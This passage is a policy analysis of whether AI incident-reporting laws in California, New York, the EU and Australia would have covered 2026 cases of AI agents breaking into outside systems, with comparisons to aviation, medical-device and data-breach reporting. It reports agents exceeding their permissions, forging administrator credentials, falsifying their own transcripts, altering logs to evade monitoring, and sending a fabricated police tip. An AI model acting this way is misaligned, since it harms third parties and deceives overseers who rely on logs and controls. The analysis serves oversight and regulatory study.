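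At the hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any developer was complying with SB 53. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the hack. The lack of a reporting duty does not prevent the state from investigating, but it meant officials had to learn of the breach some other way.

### Whether the agents deceived their developer

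Only the deception trigger could plausibly have applied, because it does not require harm. The prototype would count as a frontier model if its training used enough computing power, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its training very likely used enough. Whether the trigger applied also depends on three harder questions.

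**Did the agents use deceptive techniques against OpenAI?** METR and Redwood found false outputs in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those they had. In these cases, an agent pretended to run one command while it ran another. Agents also altered some activity logs but did not manage to change the records the transcripts came from.

The investigators concluded, however, that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The agents aimed most of their effort at the automatic scorer, and the false outputs the investigators saw were trials that a reader would easily notice. One of the worst cases they found was a malicious code change with a misleading description. Greenblatt's summary does not identify the people who would have reviewed it. If they worked at Hugging Face, the agent was deceiving its victim, not its developer.

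However, the act requires the use of deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, not an intention to fool a person. The scorer and the logs belonged to OpenAI, and its staff rely on transcripts to see what a model has done. OpenAI's technical report also provides better evidence than the logs. It describes agents forging administrator credentials, which the company's own systems accepted. A forged credential is deceptive in the ordinary sense, and here it defeated a control. This reading might count many routine hacking methods as deception, but the trigger's other conditions would still exclude most of them.

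**Was this outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior"?** OpenAI's July statement describes a test that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI could argue that forging credentials and covering one's tracks are part of advanced exploitation, so the test elicited the behavior it was designed to elicit. The act's phrase "outside of the context of an evaluation" could also support OpenAI, because every falsified transcript the investigators described came from work on ExploitGym or grew out of it.

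The opposing argument is that "this behavior" means a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. ExploitGym was designed to test whether a model could break into its assigned program, not whether it would deceive its developer in this way. An agent that falsifies its own transcript spoils that measurement, and OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended. This is the better reading, and it also fits the purpose of the exclusion, since OpenAI was not looking for deception and did not notice it at the time.

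The exclusion would not have applied to OpenAI's training runs in May, because a training run is not an evaluation. But OpenAI describes agents in those runs leaving unauthorised notes and using the internet without permission, and does not describe them falsifying anything.

**Did the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** OpenAI's own statements support the case for reporting. Its August post calls the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Its technical report describes the incident as the first known case of a collective of AI agents attacking without authorisation. If a group of agents can use forgery to gain administrator control of its developer's research cluster, it is reasonable to think that the risk of a much more harmful attack has increased.

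The case against reporting is that the deception itself, not just the attack, must demonstrate the added risk. Crude false outputs that anyone could spot are weak evidence about the chance of killing 50 people. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The company also says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the conduct as unsafe. That last point has limited force because New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, and the danger here arose inside the company.

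California's finding is easiest to defend on the question of material increase in risk. The act sets no baseline, so officials could reasonably decide that a cheating scheme that got out of control did not show such an increase. They could not safely rely on the exclusion for evaluations. The 10 August statement that the breach fell below the threshold came 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence of falsified transcripts, so it may have rested on much less information about deception than is now available online.

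### The same facts in New York and Illinois

New York's and Illinois's duties begin on 1 January 2027, so neither applied in July. Both states copied California's triggers, so if the duties had applied, three triggers would not have been met because there was no injury or catastrophe, and the deception trigger would have raised the same three questions as in California. If the breach met no trigger, a shorter deadline would not have led to a report.

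The outcome could still differ between the two states, because only New York's act requires the model to have a connection to the state. Customers could buy GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI would struggle to deny that the model was deployed in New York. But the prototype carried out most of the breach, and only a small number of OpenAI staff had used it. If those staff and their computers were outside New York, OpenAI could argue that the act did not cover its conduct.

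The New York State Legislature also defined property as "tangible or intangible", so damage to Hugging Face's source code could count towards the $1 billion threshold in the catastrophic-harm trigger. Even with the source code included, the damage would still fall short of that amount.

The version of New York's law that the Legislature passed in June 2025 would very likely have led to a different result. The breach involved unrequested behaviour by models and a critical failure of controls, both of which could trigger that version's reporting duty before any harm occurred. OpenAI might have disputed the evidence of increased risk, but the absence of injuries would not have exempted it from reporting.

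### What OpenAI told the European Union, and under which duty

On 31 July, a European Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official gave no date, but OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July, so its notice probably came on one of those two days. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reports.

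The legal basis for the notice is less clear. The official said OpenAI had informed the Commission, but did not mention Article 55 of the AI Act or a serious incident report. The Commission distinguishes between being informed of an incident and receiving a formal report. After another OpenAI incident in 2026, a spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, but that OpenAI had not sent a formal incident report. The Commission confirmed that it had received a formal report on a third incident, involving a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. These accounts include no such confirmation for the Hugging Face breach, so the July notice may or may not have been a formal report.

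OpenAI would have lost little by filing formally. As act legal notes, the Commission does not regard a serious incident report as an admission of wrongdoing.

The Act required a report only if the breach met its definition of a serious incident. The breach did not kill anyone, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. "Serious harm to property", as DLA Piper quotes the definition, fits better because the agents took over servers and copied private code. The other possibility is an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which would depend on whether the agents exposed personal data. In July, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether they had taken customer or partner data.

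The breach is much easier to classify under the Code of Practice. It was a successful cyberattack on another company's live systems, so it falls within the five-day tier for serious cybersecurity breaches. A signatory that became aware of its model's role on 20 July would have had until 25 July to report. The briefing came well within that time, but it would satisfy the Code only if it contained the required information.

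It is also unclear whether the Act covers testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers argued in October that the Act's research exemption covers it. The argument is strongest for the prototype, which OpenAI never intended to sell. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, although the copies in the test ran with reduced safeguards and played a minor part. If the exemption covers the whole episode, OpenAI had no duty to report and its briefing was voluntary. Bastians and Herbosch, however, consider the breach reportable.

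The Commission appears to consider testing within its remit. Constantin cites a Euronews report that it is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin notes that her outlet had not verified the report. Even a complete notification would have had a limited effect, because the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers share lessons with one another. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out both gaps.

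### When reports would have been due

If the breach had qualified under every law and the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. Both dates come after the attack and OpenAI's public statement of 21 July. The 12 days between the deadlines would have made little difference to Hugging Face, which had already stopped the intrusion.

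The result changes if the clock starts at one of the earlier events that staff noticed. The table gives the deadline for each possible start, with the attack beginning on 11 July.

| Clock starts | What staff had noticed | 72 hours | 5 days (EU Code) | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Message board and forbidden internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | Probing of the research network | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
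| 5 July | Agents in control of an internal service | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI's link to the Hugging Face breach | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

If the reporting clock started in late May, even the slowest report would have reached a government 31 days before the attack. If it started on 27 June or 5 July, a 72-hour report would still have arrived before the attack. A 15-day report would have been due on the attack's second day if the clock started on 27 June, and a week after the attack ended if it started on 5 July.

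No reporting deadline under the enacted state laws could have started on those earlier dates without evidence of the kind of deception those laws cover, because nobody had been injured. The EU Code comes slightly closer to requiring a report, because on 26 May agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, which was arguably a small cybersecurity breach. It would be hard to call that breach serious, and OpenAI has found no evidence that it was connected to the July attack.

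SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts as a company's discovery of an incident. A clock could have started in late May if any employee's knowledge is enough, but not if the people responsible for incident response must know, because the leaders handling the July incident did not know what their colleagues had seen. Starting the clock only when those people know would give a company with poor internal communication more time to report than a company whose staff pass on their concerns.

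Even 20 July may be too early a start date for the deception trigger, the only state trigger the breach could have met. OpenAI knew that day that its agents were probably involved in an attack, but it has not published when staff first learned that agents had falsified transcripts. If they learned this only when they reviewed the transcripts in August, California's 15-day deadline could have fallen in late August or September.

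### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed the breach "would have been covered by SB 1047", because the bill offered several ways to trigger it. He has an interest in saying so as the bill's author and a candidate for Congress. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. The two statements are compatible, since a strong law can still miss an important case.

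Judging by the text of SB 1047, he is probably right. The breach fits two of the kinds of incident that the bill listed. The models attacked Hugging Face on their own, without a user's request, and the technical controls on them failed badly. The list did not require an injury and made no exception for evaluations, so OpenAI could not have used the arguments that protect it under SB 53.

OpenAI's remaining defence would have been to contest the word "demonstrably", arguing that the attack revealed what its models could already do without making a catastrophe more likely. This argument has some merit, because uncovering a danger in a test does not create it. But for part of 12 and 13 July, agents that no human was directing held administrator-level access to systems of a company that many AI developers depend on, which made serious damage more likely than if the agents had stayed in their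 test environment. It is harder to show that the possible damage came close to the bill's $500 million threshold, and a court might have wanted more evidence than anyone has published.

Under SB 1047's 72-hour deadline, a report on the breach itself would have been due by 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public. The bill would have made a bigger difference if the takeover on 5 July had counted as a critical failure of controls, because the Attorney General would then have received a report by 8 July, three days before the attack. The internet access in late May is less likely to have counted, because it would have been hard to show at that stage any added risk of mass casualties or huge losses.

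A report on 8 July might not have prevented anything. OpenAI had already restarted its tests, believing it had fixed the problem, and the report would presumably have said so. The Attorney General could have seen the danger only if the report had included what the internal team saw in May.

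## Incidents of 2026 that were discovered or reported months later

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for most of that time, so a deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident would not yet have begun. Even a strict deadline of this kind would have brought the notice forward by about four weeks at most. To report any earlier than that, OpenAI would have had to check its own records sooner.

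### The Medicare portal

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces most of OpenAI's account. The company had asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and discovered a way into the non-public part of the site, where it ran commands and read internal files and source code while still looking for the figures. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

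OpenAI found the break-in only because it began reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face breach in July. It dates the discovery to "mid-August". According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, government papers tabled in parliament on 23 November show that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August. Someone at the company may have noticed it earlier.

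The usual figure of 84 days counts from a US date to an Australian one. The agent entered the site between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, and OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time. The gap is 83 days if both dates come from the same country's calendar. The one-day difference hardly matters here, but it could decide whether a company had met a deadline counted in calendar days. Of the 84 days, 55 passed before 12 August and 29 after it.

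### What a deadline could have shortened

The table shows when a report would have been due if a law had covered the break-in.

| Deadline | Due if the clock started on 12 August | Days after the break-in | Due if staff had noticed on 18 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 15 August | 58 | 21 June |
| 15 days | 27 August | 70 | 3 July |
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 84 | Not applicable |

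A 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by 26 days, and a 15-day deadline by 14 days. Under either deadline, detecting the break-in on the day it happened would have brought the report forward by far more.

California's law would probably not have required a report, because the break-in injured nobody and no published account describes the agent deceiving OpenAI. The EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits better and would have fallen on 17 August. But that report would have gone to the European AI Office, and someone there would have had to warn Australia, so such a report may not reach a victim abroad.

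The weakness that the agent had used stayed open until Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took the site offline on 15 September, five days after the email arrived. If it had responded as quickly to a report on 15 August, it would have taken the site offline on 20 August, giving an outside attacker 26 fewer days to find the same weakness.

Evidence can also be lost when an organisation is notified late. If it deletes its server logs after 60 days, its records of 18 June would disappear on 17 August. A report on 15 August would leave it two days to save them, and a report on 27 August would come too late. Services Australia still had logs, and in mid-September its staff were comparing them with OpenAI's description of what the model had done.

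### Why OpenAI waited 29 days

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to learn more of the facts before contacting those affected. He called the response "not good enough" and said it was better to inform people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

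The notice was still inaccurate after the extra four weeks. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, the statement that Gibson reproduces listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. A brief warning in August, followed by corrections, would have been more useful to Services Australia than a fuller account in September that was wrong about credentials.

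Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, during the delay, and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post citing the Guardian. Whether Altman knew about it is not public. If he did not, a law that counted only senior executives' knowledge would have started the reporting period even later.

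OpenAI also sent its email to a public inbox for security tip-offs, which the agency checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff read the email the next afternoon and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency, on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September. A law that named a recipient with staff on duty could have shortened the delay by several days.

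Starting a deadline when an organisation becomes aware of an incident does not guarantee a prompt report either. Australia requires organisations to assess a suspected breach of personal data within 30 days. iTnews reported in *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* that federal auditors found the agency had notified the privacy regulator of 117 of 165 such breaches 50 or more days after becoming aware of them. OpenAI's 29 days were shorter, but Services Australia was working under different rules and had to assess whether each breach was notifiable.

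### The Anthropic and Google tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came at least 91 days after the earliest test. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, the tests ran on machines connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, although the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation.

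The misunderstanding may also explain why nobody reported the problem at the time. A tester who believed the targets were simulated would have seen a log of a successful break-in as an ordinary test result. Monitoring would have caught the problem only if it had checked who owned the target computers.

During a test in May, Google's Gemini model broke into several systems by guessing login details, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Google confirmed this in September, after a press report. The table lists two more cases. In one, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic did not detect it for 72 days. In the other, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and Mission Local credits Reuters with revealing the company's involvement.

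| Incident in 2026 | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google: several systems | May | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | About 28 September | Unknown | Unknown |
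| OpenAI: German website | May | Unknown | Unknown | September |

Most of these delays cannot be divided between late discovery and late reporting, because the discovery dates are unknown. A 72-hour reporting deadline could have removed nearly all of Google's four-month delay if the company learned of its breaches in May, but it would have removed almost none if the company learned of them from a journalist in September. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company was late to look for an incident or knew about it and kept quiet, unless the law requires the company to record when it found out.

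### The incentive not to look

The deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer with weak monitoring gets more time. For example, two companies' agents might break into the same hospital on 1 March 2027, in circumstances covered by a law with a 72-hour reporting deadline. The first company reviews its logs every week, finds the break-in on 8 March and must report it by 11 March. The second reviews its logs once a year, finds the break-in on 1 December and reports it on 4 December. Both meet the deadline. A third company that never reviews its logs might never have to report.

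Looking for past incidents is also expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, which used around 7,000 specialised processors to work through about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by early October. Each discovery brings bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, and under a reporting law it would also bring a deadline for reporting the incident.

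Developers still have reasons to look for incidents. An agent that attacks strangers may also attack its developer, as the Hugging Face episode showed, and a company that doesn't look may first learn of its own breach from a newspaper. OpenAI did its review although no law required it, and no published evidence shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google deliberately avoided looking. But the risk of being exposed by others is a weak incentive when the victim has noticed nothing. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

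### Monitoring, logs and what a developer should have known

The most direct remedy is a duty to monitor. If OpenAI had been required to check every run with internet access within a week, it should have found the Medicare break-in by 25 June, and a report due within 72 hours would have reached a government by 28 June, 74 days before the email. The EU Code already requires signatories to search outside sources such as media reports for incidents, but nobody outside OpenAI had reported this one. In mid-October, the US standards agency NIST and two federal security agencies published recommended practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. They recommend monitoring the model, the software that runs it, the computer it runs on and the network. The TechRadar piece objects that this list leaves out the accounts and access tokens that agents use to act on other people's systems.

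A law that requires developers to monitor their AI systems is hard to write well. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, far too many for people to read, so the company relies on AI models to sort them. A law could require weekly reviews without ensuring that they are any good. Limiting how many runs can reach the internet may be easier, and it reduces both the number of break-ins and the number of runs to check. OpenAI has since tightened its network restrictions.

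Discovering an incident months later also depends on having kept the records. OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A developer that deleted its logs every 30 days could not have found a June break-in in August. The EU Code requires signatories to keep information about serious incidents for five years, but this does not clearly cover raw logs that might contain evidence of an unnoticed incident. Developers would also need to store those logs where agents cannot alter them.

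A stricter rule would start the reporting period when a developer should have known about an incident, meaning when a careful developer would have found it. Reasonable belief, which is Illinois's standard and part of New York's, does not go this far, because a company has probably not learned what is in a log that nobody has opened. If careful monitoring would have caught the Medicare break-in the day it happened, a 15-day report would have been due on 3 July.

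A company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, so such a rule works by threatening a penalty later. That threat could also discourage reporting. On 12 August, OpenAI would have had to choose between reporting a break-in, and admitting it was already 40 days late, or saying nothing about an event the victim would probably never discover. A company in that position needs some assurance that reporting late will hurt it less than staying silent. Hindsight could also make a company look more negligent than it was, since one bad run among several billion is much easier to spot once someone knows where to look.

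### Australia's plan for compulsory reports

Australia is now planning its own reporting duty. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review he had ordered after the break-in. He told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome such a law and acknowledged that giving notice was voluntary.

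The recommendation only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that it creates no duty and sets no start date. The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027, with a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly".

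"Misaligned behaviour", meaning actions that a model's developer did not intend, would be a very broad trigger for reporting before harm occurs. OpenAI's agents also tried to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They failed, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. That near miss could be reportable under the recommended wording, but so could a model ignoring a harmless instruction in a test. The bill will need a threshold, which PM&C's *Terms of Reference* list among the subjects for the review to advise on.

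The review also recommended that officials consider a new crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Explaining the need for reform, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The offence could give developers a reason to monitor their models, because a company that never checked its logs would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps. But the offence would apply only after a model had done harm, and the Medicare break-in did little harm.

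The Australian government has not decided how long companies will have to report, but it expects to give those that report on time some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. If "on time" means soon after discovery, the protection would encourage a company in OpenAI's position on 12 August to report, but it would not encourage companies to look for incidents. The bill could encourage both by protecting only companies that had also reviewed their agents' runs on a fixed schedule.

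## Early and near-miss reporting in aviation, medical devices and cybersecurity

American aviation has collected reports of near misses since 1976, and US medical device makers must report dangerous malfunctions even if no patient was hurt. Since 2018, the EU has required companies to report personal data breaches within 72 hours. Aviation's near-miss reports have contributed to lasting safety rules, but they arrive in very large numbers. Some medical device makers have reported months late despite a legal deadline. Short deadlines are workable when the law accepts an incomplete first report and requires the rest later.

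### A near miss six weeks before a crash

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

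If near misses had to be reported, even a 30-day deadline would have put the report in the authorities' hands about 12 days before the crash on 1 December. That could have helped if someone had passed the warning on to TWA's crews in those 12 days. If only accidents had to be reported, there would have been no report before the crash, however short the deadline.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA asked NASA to run it because pilots might not trust a system run by the agency that enforces the rules. Anyone involved in a flight, from pilots to mechanics, can report something unsafe to NASA. An analyst removes the details that would identify the reporter. NASA alerts the responsible organisation if a report points to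 a hazard that needs fixing, and publishes the most useful reports in an online database.

Reporting is voluntary, and the FAA may not use the reports to discipline anyone. A pilot who broke a rule by accident can also avoid a civil penalty by filing within 10 days, according to AVweb's *NASA Forms*. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, and the programme excludes accidents and crimes. The 10-day limit gives pilots a reason to report promptly, but unlike with the deadlines in AI laws, a pilot who misses it has broken no reporting rule. Some proposals would offer AI developers a comparable safe harbour.

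Accidents have a separate, compulsory reporting system. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, of any accident and of a short list of serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls. They may also have to file follow-up reports, according to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. A NASA slide presentation (2021) describes ASRS as a complement to such systems that focuses on the precursors of the most severe events. Aviation therefore uses separate reports for separate purposes. Investigators get a fast notice that names the aircraft, while researchers get many more confidential accounts from people who could otherwise have kept quiet.

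### What 2.3 million reports changed

ASRS received about 400 reports a month when it started. In 2023 it received 106,087, an average of 8,841 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. According to the anniversary newsletter, ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although the newsletter's table for February 2026 shows 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots.

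Few of these reports lead to an immediate warning. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports in 50 years and issued about 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest some years ago that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days, but staff fully processed only 20% of them. The programme's funding had not risen since 1997, while the number of reports had repeatedly reached record highs.

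The larger benefits have come from patterns across many reports. NASA says ASRS played a key part, in about 1979, in developing crew resource management, a method of training crews to communicate and share decisions. It also says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. ASRS reports also helped start work on the collision avoidance system TCAS.

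NASA is describing its own programme here, and other research and several major accidents also influenced these changes. NASA acknowledges in the newsletter that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. The FAA says that ASRS receives reports of only some incidents, and that reporters may misjudge what happened or write partly to reduce their own blame. A rise in reports about one airport could mean that it has become more dangerous, or just that more pilots there have heard of ASRS.

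ASRS is therefore good at revealing hazards but poor at measuring how common they are. Such a system would still suit one purpose of AI incident reports, which is to reveal unforeseen kinds of failure.

### Reporting a malfunction as if it will happen again

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report some malfunctions even if no one has been harmed. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to within 30 calendar days. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that "would be likely to cause or contribute to" death or serious injury if it happened again.

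Suppose a nurse tests an infusion pump before connecting it to a patient, and it delivers ten times the dose she set. Nobody is hurt, but the maker has to report the fault because it could hurt the next patient.

FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), a guide that does not bind courts or companies, interprets "likely" broadly. Manufacturers should presume that a malfunction will recur and report it if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is "not remote". This would be a helpful approach for California's deception trigger, which gives no baseline for judging an increase in risk. Under a similar rule, developers would consider what could happen if a model did the same thing again, perhaps with a worse outcome. They would still disagree about some cases, but they would not first have to calculate how dangerous the model was before the incident.

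The FDA's rules are also clearer than SB 53 about whose knowledge starts the deadline. The 30 days start when any employee learns of information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. If SB 53 had the same rule, an engineer's discovery would start the deadline even if no executive knew about it.

After a device maker hears about a problem, the FDA expects it to contact the hospital, test the device where possible, and investigate the cause of each event. Not having asked the hospital yet is not an acceptable reason to leave a line of the form blank.

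Some events have a much shorter deadline. A manufacturer has five working days to report after learning that an event requires action to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health", according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit a five-day report*. It may learn this from a trend across several reports that each looked harmless alone. The five days start when someone with relevant supervisory or reporting duties understands the need for action, so a junior employee's knowledge is not enough. The FDA had proposed three days but changed this to five in the final rule (Federal Register, 1995).

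The FDA can also issue a written request that requires a device maker to report a particular kind of event within five working days. The requirement covers every later event of that kind involving similar devices, for as long as the request specifies. If New York's new office had this power, it could respond to one worrying escape by requiring fast reports of similar escapes, without waiting for the Legislature to change the deadline for all incidents.

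### Late reports and missing ones

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) is the best available measurement of whether makers meet their deadline. It covers September 2019 to December 2022 and compares the date a maker said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. The counts in the table come from *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, a summary by the study's publisher, BMJ Group, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

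| Event | Reports | Sent after 30 days | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| All | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 13.5% |

Malfunctions made up 65% of the 4.4 million reports the FDA received. If the law had required reports only after harm, the FDA would have received about 1.6 million. Companies filed malfunction reports late only slightly more often than injury reports.

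About two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. Shortening the deadline from 30 days to three would not obviously have made companies that were already five months behind report sooner. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of all late reports, which suggests that the FDA could have greatly reduced late reporting by pursuing them. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices.

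BMJ Group gives a higher figure in its summary, saying that companies failed to submit over 1.2 million reports on time. This total includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which were presumably on time. The true share of late reports is between 13.5% and 29%, if companies supplied the dates honestly. The study could not show why companies reported late, or whether the delays harmed any patients.

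The study could measure lateness only because the FDA's form has a field for the date the maker learned of the event. California, New York and Illinois require the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so nobody could repeat the study with their reports unless the states added the discovery date to their forms.

A study of filed reports also misses events that manufacturers never reported. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, a critique by an advocacy group, argues that reporting controlled by manufacturers severely undercounts harm. It cites Philips Respironics, which received thousands of complaints between 2010 and 2021 about parts inside breathing machines breaking down and releasing toxic material. An editorial published with the BMJ study recommends active surveillance, in which researchers look for signs of harm in routine patient records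 instead of relying on manufacturers to report it.

Hospitals provide a partial check on device makers' reporting. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within 10 working days. They may report malfunctions but don't have to, so the check is weakest for near misses, which only a pre-harm trigger covers.

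A large number of reports may also leave less time to investigate each one. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million events from 2015 to 2019, and makers reported evaluating the device in only 37% of them. The low figure does not prove neglect, since some makers presumably never got the device back, but it shows that a large collection of reports can contain far fewer examined failures.

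### Two 72-hour rules for security breaches

Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. European data protection authorities consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that the breach has compromised personal data, and they allow a short initial investigation to find out.

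The GDPR requires organizations to report data breaches even when no one has suffered a loss. If a thief steals a hospital's patient records, the hospital has to report the theft without waiting to see whether anyone misuses them. It is exempt only if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, for example because strong encryption makes the stolen files unreadable.

Companies that are unsure whether to report an incident have an incentive to do so, because they may be fined for reporting late but lose little by reporting unnecessarily. The GDPR also limits under-reporting by requiring organisations to document every breach, including those they decide not to report, in records the authority can inspect later. SB 53's reporting clause does not require such records.

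The United States is preparing a similar deadline for critical infrastructure. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered organisations to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. Public.Law's *Reporting of cybersecurity incidents* shows that New York already counts the deadline for its own towns and public authorities from reasonable belief. Its rule does not use the word "determination" that complicates the RAISE Act. Reports must also state whether the town or authority wants the state's help, so officials can act on an early warning.

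CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting deadline is not yet in force. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. It held more meetings with industry in June 2026, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), and then missed a September target as well. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to take effect early in 2027.

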